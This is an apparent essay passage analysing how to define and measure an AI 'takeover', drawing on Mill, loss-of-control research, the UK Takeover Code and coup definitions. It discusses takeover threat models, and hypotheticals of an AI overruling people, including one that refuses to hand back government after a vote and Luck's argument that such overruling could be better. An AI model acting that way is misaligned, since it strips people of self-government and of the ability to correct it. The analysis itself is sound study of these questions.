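An expiry date doesn't help much if nobody else can do the work. Mill described the Russian Czar as powerless against his own bureaucracy. The Czar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the bureaucracy or against its will. Mill thought a revolution in other countries might replace the ruler, but the bureaucracy would carry on much as before because nobody else could take its place. He expected this danger to grow as an administration became more efficient and recruited abler people. If he was right, the qualities that make AI worth delegating to also make the delegation hard to reverse. The Czar's officials could block his decrees by not carrying them out, whereas the ministries' systems do as they are told, but in both cases the right to dismiss is of little use without a replacement.

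In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill also imagined a good despot who could manage everything well. One man of "superhuman mental activity" would run the affairs of a "mentally passive people". They might lose the abilities they would need to govern themselves again, however well he treated them.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every advanced alien civilisation before it can become a threat. An AI that could overrule people would prevent the attacks, while one that could never act against their interests would not. Luck thinks the future with the AI that could overrule people is better. He also points out that parents dominate their children, and that removing all of this power would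 harm the children.

Luck's example shows that domination can sometimes make things better, but it is convincing partly because readers know the AI is right. The people in the story would presumably think it was stopping them from defending themselves, and if they couldn't check its reasoning, they couldn't tell a wise intervention from a disastrous one. Like Davidson's example of the ten-year-old, the comparison with parents also leaves out that children grow up and take over their own affairs. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

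### Whether "takeover" should describe or condemn

Suppose a country votes, after years of open debate, to hand its government permanently to an AI system. The system shares the people's values and governs well, and nobody can reverse the decision.

This is a takeover only on a broad, neutral definition that covers any case in which AI systems end up governing, however they got there and whatever they value. It isn't one on Bales's definition, because nobody seized anything, but he would still count the people as disenfranchised, even though they voted for this. It isn't one on Christiano's definition either, which requires that the AI systems in charge don't share our values.

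Christiano's definition suits his purpose of estimating how likely AI is to turn out badly. A forecast that put this country in the same category as a violent coup by hostile machines would be hard to use. But if the system's values slowly drifted away from the people's over the next century, a takeover would occur at some point on his definition, even though the system was governing just as it had the day before. People who couldn't check its values wouldn't know. And any developer who sincerely believed that its system had good values could deny planning a takeover, whatever power it meant to give the system.

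Theorists of power have faced a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts that Lukes originally held that one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a way contrary to its interests. On that definition, an AI that served people perfectly would never exercise power over them, even if it made every decision in their lives. The sociologist Max Weber had defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will "despite resistance". On his definition, whether an AI has power depends on what would happen if people objected, so it could have power over people who were entirely happy with it.

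The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserves "domination" for unjust or oppressive power over others, which leaves "power-over" as a neutral term. "Takeover" probably works best as a neutral term too, with other words for saying that a particular takeover was wrong. Luck mentions a hijacked plane whose passengers all get off safely after a few traumatic days. The outcome could have been far worse, but it was still a hijacking. A neutral term also lets people agree that something is a takeover while disagreeing about whether it would be bad. The main drawback is that "takeover" sounds like an accusation, so some people will hear an unintended criticism of the country's voters.

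Consent still matters under a neutral definition, because it affects who is responsible. Simone de Beauvoir thought that a person's decline from freedom into merely submitting to circumstances is always an evil. She considered it a moral fault if the person consents to it and oppression if someone else inflicts it. Similarly, the country's vote makes its citizens partly responsible for the loss of self-government, but it is still a loss.

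People can also withdraw their consent. Suppose that fifty years later the country votes to take its government back, and the system refuses because it correctly predicts that people would govern worse. It now holds power against their will, which looks much more like a seizure than the original handover did. Under Christiano's definition, it still isn't a takeover if the system shares the people's values. But if people value governing themselves, a system that overrules their vote doesn't fully share their values.

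## How much control makes a takeover, and how lasting it must be

In the opening case, people took a generation to lose the ability to change course, and no single purchase or retirement seems to have caused the loss. Nobody there could name the date it happened, whereas people in the country that votes to hand its government to an AI system know the date of the handover.

Many retirements could add up to a takeover even if no single one turns a society that people control into one they don't. If that were impossible, then by the same reasoning nobody would ever grow old, because no single day turns a young person into an old one. Yet a six-year-old is young and a ninety-year-old is old, even if it's hard to say which a fifty-year-old is. Philosophers disagree about which step in the reasoning is wrong. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know, and others think the middle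 cases have no definite answer. Hardly any of them accept the conclusion that small steps can never add up to such a change.

A case is clear if reasonable people would classify it the same way wherever they drew the line. Suppose that over several years, a ministry's staff go from being able to check every figure in its budget to being able to check none. One official thinks the ministry has lost control of the budget once staff can't check half the figures, and another thinks it has lost control only when they can't check any. They will disagree about the middle years, but they will agree that the ministry had control in the first year and had lost it by the last.

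The vague boundary does cause a practical problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when it happened, especially in advance. Safety engineers have similar trouble with ordinary machinery. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes how control systems degrade while nothing goes wrong, because organisations become complacent or operators' understanding goes out of date. A later event then exposes several weaknesses at once. The paper recommends regular audits, which can find such weaknesses even if people disagree about when control ended.

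People can also disagree because they are measuring different things. If one person looks at who receives society's income and another at who makes its decisions, setting a more precise threshold for either measure won't reduce their disagreement.

### Share of income or wealth

Income is probably the easiest candidate to measure, but people could live well or badly on a small share of it. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In a forum discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that its notion of disempowerment fails to distinguish two futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well and are generally treated well. In the other, AI keeps them in permanent poverty and oppression.

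Barnett thinks the first future is acceptable and more or less what will happen by default, while the second is much worse and less likely. He objected that the paper shows that something in this broad range could happen, then implies it would be bad, although the range includes good outcomes. Dung agreed that he could have explained the term more clearly, but said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He also thought both futures would be significant.

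Arithmetic supports Barnett's distinction. Suppose people now receive all the world's income, and their number stays the same. If their share falls to 1% while the economy grows 1,000-fold, they receive ten times as much as before. If the economy grows only 50-fold, they receive half as much. A threshold of 1% would put both outcomes in the same category.

Barnett's two futures roughly match Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Average income doesn't fully separate the two either, since people with ten times as much money could still go hungry if markets stopped maintaining the supply chains that bring them food.

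Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment can be harmful. Almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations, such as calculations that people can't understand and have no use for. They would count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett replied that aristocrats lost influence as a class during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off, because the economy was growing. This shows that a group can lose relative power without becoming poorer. But aristocrats lost power to other people, and could still rely on laws and institutions that those people needed for themselves. If AI systems held nearly all the power, they might not need any institution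 that also protected people.

Income and wealth have a more basic fault as measures of who is in control. The AI systems in the opening case own and earn nothing, but an adviser with no wealth may still decide how everyone else uses theirs. Barnett also observes that it is trivial to pick out groups of people who together control over 99% of the world's wealth. These groups don't take over the world, largely because their members don't act together. A large share of wealth gives a group control only if its members can coordinate how they use it.

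### Share of decisions

Counting decisions seems to be a better measure of control, but the result depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a hospital's AI system adjusts 10,000 drips a day, and its board decides once a year which wards to keep open. The system makes well over 99.99% of the decisions, but nobody would say it runs the hospital.

It may be better to look for decisions that determine who makes the other decisions than to weight decisions by how many people or how much money they affect, because people would disagree about how much more the board's decisions should count. The board can replace the system that adjusts the drips, but not vice versa. If the board came to rely on AI advice it couldn't check about which AI systems to buy, what goals to give them and when to replace them, the hospital would be much closer to a takeover, even though the number of decisions made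 by AI had hardly changed.

Measuring the share of decisions made by AI doesn't solve the problem of the directors who sign everything. When a person approves a decision, whether AI made it depends on who has real authority over it, so the measured share is only as reliable as the method used to assign each decision to AI or to a person.

### Switching off one system, or all of them

AI might have taken over even if people can still shut it down, because a working switch is of little use to people who depend on a system too heavily to turn it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adds that powerful investors may resist a shutdown, and that officials who staked their reputations on the system may find it hard to admit that one is needed.

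A government willing to switch off any one AI system might still be unable to switch them all off at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 20 ministries and that running one without AI takes 400 people who can do the work unaided. Each ministry still has 50 such people, so the country has 1,000. A ministry that switches off its system can borrow people from the others. Two ministries can do this at once, since they need 800 people, but three can't, since they would need 1,200.

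If an inspector visited the 20 ministries one at a time and switched off each one's AI system for a day, every ministry would pass the test. The inspector might report that every AI system in the government was under human control. That would be true of each system individually, but the government as a whole couldn't do without AI.

The ministries' position gets worse even if nobody buys another system. If 10% of the skilled people retire each year and nobody replaces them, 729 are left after three years, enough for only one ministry to switch off its system. After nine years about 387 are left, too few for any ministry to do so. In this model, the last ministry loses that ability on an exact date, but people would know it only if they were counting the skilled people who remained.

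Suppose the government decides to reverse the arrangement while it still has 1,000 skilled people. It needs 8,000 to run every ministry. If it trains 700 a year and 10% of its skilled people still retire each year, it can never have more than 7,000, because at that level retirements equal the number of new recruits. If it trains 900 a year, it will have enough people after 20 years. A modest difference in how many people the government can train each year therefore determines whether the arrangement is permanent or just very slow to undo.

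The difficulty of reversal seems to me the best of the candidate measures, since it covers both the switches and the people needed afterwards. It still requires judgement, because a rich country at peace might accept twenty years of expensive training, while a country whose rivals kept using AI throughout might find that impossible. Someone who says that a takeover has happened because reversal is too difficult should therefore say who would pay for it, how long it would take, and whether other countries would be reversing course too.

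How long AI has been in charge doesn't determine whether people can end its control. A country that has handed its courts to AI and can't take them back after two years, because it has closed its law schools and dismissed its judges, is a stronger case of takeover than one that has freely renewed the same arrangement for a century.

### Severity, persistence and the path

Apollo Research proposes grading loss of control on two scales. Stix and colleagues define *severity* by how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm can mean stopping the AI system from doing more damage, or stopping a process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. Similarly, a government in the opening case might stop handing over new decisions but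 be unable to take back those it has already handed over.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion, an American threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Strict loss of control means harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. They say none of these boundaries is meant to be exact. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict.

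The two scales are more useful than the graph that Stix and colleagues draw with them. It was hard to estimate the economic damage from persistence separately, so they used the same damage estimate for both scales. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't show harm that is mild but very hard to stop. The opening case may be an example of such harm, and it might not even register as economic damage, since people could be getting richer. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, so they don't claim to have graded such cases.

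The path to an outcome can also be sudden or gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically brought about by one misaligned superintelligence whose influence spreads through every part of society. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular areas, which interact and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse.

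Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. By then, AI has degraded public debate with convincing fakes, filled homes with insecure devices, extended surveillance and put many people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or one another can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

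This story builds gradually to a sudden collapse, which can be dated to the cyberattack. The opening case is gradual throughout and needn't end in a collapse. The story also isn't clearly a takeover, because nobody seems to be governing afterwards. The collapse destroys control without giving it to the AI systems. So we can't infer from the pace of a change whether AI ends up in charge.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since many of the supply chains and businesses it disrupted later recovered. Kasirzadeh's account of the accumulative path also allows for temporary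 recoveries. A society could therefore cross a threshold, recover and cross it again, which is a reason to call a loss of control a takeover only if it lasts for some time.

### Thirty per cent of the votes

The Takeover Code, which governs takeovers of many companies in the United Kingdom, defines control as an interest in shares carrying at least 30% of the votes, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Under Rule 9, anyone who reaches this level must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares, as must anyone who already holds between 30% and 50% and increases their percentage.

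A shareholder with 30% of the votes can often win because many others don't take part. If shareholders with only 55% of the votes take part, 30% is a majority, and so is 29%. Drawing the line at exactly 30% is therefore partly arbitrary, but it has the advantage that everyone knows in advance where the line is.

A shareholder can cross the threshold for control without doing anything. Suppose an investor holds 29 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the company buys back 5 million from other shareholders. The Takeover Panel's *RS 2015/2* (2015) explains that percentages leave out shares the company holds in itself, so the investor now has 29 million of 95 million, or about 30.5%.

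Under the version of Rule 37 set out in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2025/1* (2025), which took effect on 4 February 2026, the increase counts as an acquisition for the purposes of Rule 9, even though the investor bought nothing. But the Panel, which administers the Code, will normally excuse the investor from making an offer. It normally won't if the investor, or anyone acting in concert with them, bought shares when they had reason to believe that this particular buyback would happen. Knowing only that the company had general permission to buy back shares doesn't usually matter.

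The rule is stricter for directors and people acting in concert with them, who may have influenced the buyback. If the buyback would oblige one of them to make an offer, the company can't go ahead without a waiver from the Panel, which the Panel normally grants only if independent shareholders approve.

The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) calls the investor who merely benefits an "innocent bystander", and gives an example with a larger jump. A company's founder has six shares with ten votes each, and other people have 40 ordinary shares with one vote each. An investor who owns 15 of those 40 shares has 15% of the votes. If the founder's shares become ordinary ones, perhaps because the founder retires, the investor has 15 votes out of 46, or about 33%.

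The Panel will normally excuse this investor too, unless the founder's extra votes ended on a date fixed in advance or the investor had reason to believe that the event ending them would happen. One respondent to the Panel's consultation noted that some events, such as a founder's death, are certain to happen but at an unknown time. The Panel answered that an investor has reason to believe an event will happen if they know of it privately or it has been publicly announced, as with a founder's forthcoming resignation.

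Two features of these rules carry over well to AI. First, someone can acquire control because of what other people do, so the lack of any attempt doesn't settle whether AI systems have acquired it. Second, under the Code, a holder's knowledge can affect what they must do about their control, but not whether they have it. Similarly, what an AI system or its developer foresaw could affect who should answer for the result without affecting whether the system has control.

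Third, the Code adds people's votes together only if they are acting in concert. A hundred unconnected investors with 1% each don't control a company, though together they hold every vote. By the same reasoning, control in the opening case is dispersed among the AI systems, which counts against calling the case a takeover. This dispersal would matter much less if most of the systems ran on copies of one model that reliably made the same choices, since treating them as separate holders might then be artificial.

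Other features of the takeover rules don't apply to AI. Nobody records influence over society as a percentage, so nobody could see it rise from 29% to 30.5%. The Panel may excuse an investor who agrees to sell the excess shares, but a ministry has no equivalent way to reduce its dependence on AI. A mandatory offer lets the other shareholders sell and leave, whereas people have no similar way to leave a society they no longer control. The Panel is also independent of the companies it regulates, while a panel that judged whether AI had taken over might itself rely on AI.

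### Seven days in power

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

This definition works well for a seizure by AI systems. An attempt would have a date, and observers could record it even if it failed. Requiring a minimum period in power would also keep a seizure reversed the next morning from counting as a takeover. But parts of the definition would need to change. AI systems aren't members of the state's elite in the usual sense. They might also seize power covertly and act overtly only long after gaining control, or never.

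The definition doesn't fit structural dominance, which involves no attempt and often nothing illegal. Political scientists face a similar difficulty with elected leaders who gradually weaken the checks on their power, such as courts, legislatures and the press, often by lawful means. Nancy Bermeo calls this *executive aggrandizement*, a form of *democratic backsliding*, and political scientists haven't stretched the word "coup" to cover it. The separate term doesn't imply that backsliding is less serious than a coup, since a country can lose its democracy through either.

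This is a good precedent for distinguishing seizure from structural dominance, whichever of them one calls a takeover. The parallel is weaker on who benefits, because executive aggrandizement has a leader who gains power and usually wants it, while the opening case may have no such leader.

The seven-day rule can't simply be copied either. A week is a reasonable test of a coup because a deposed government and its supporters usually resist at once if they can. In the opening case, most people don't object until a generation has passed, so neither a week nor a decade without objections would show that they had lost control. A fair test would need a serious attempt to change course and enough time for it to succeed.
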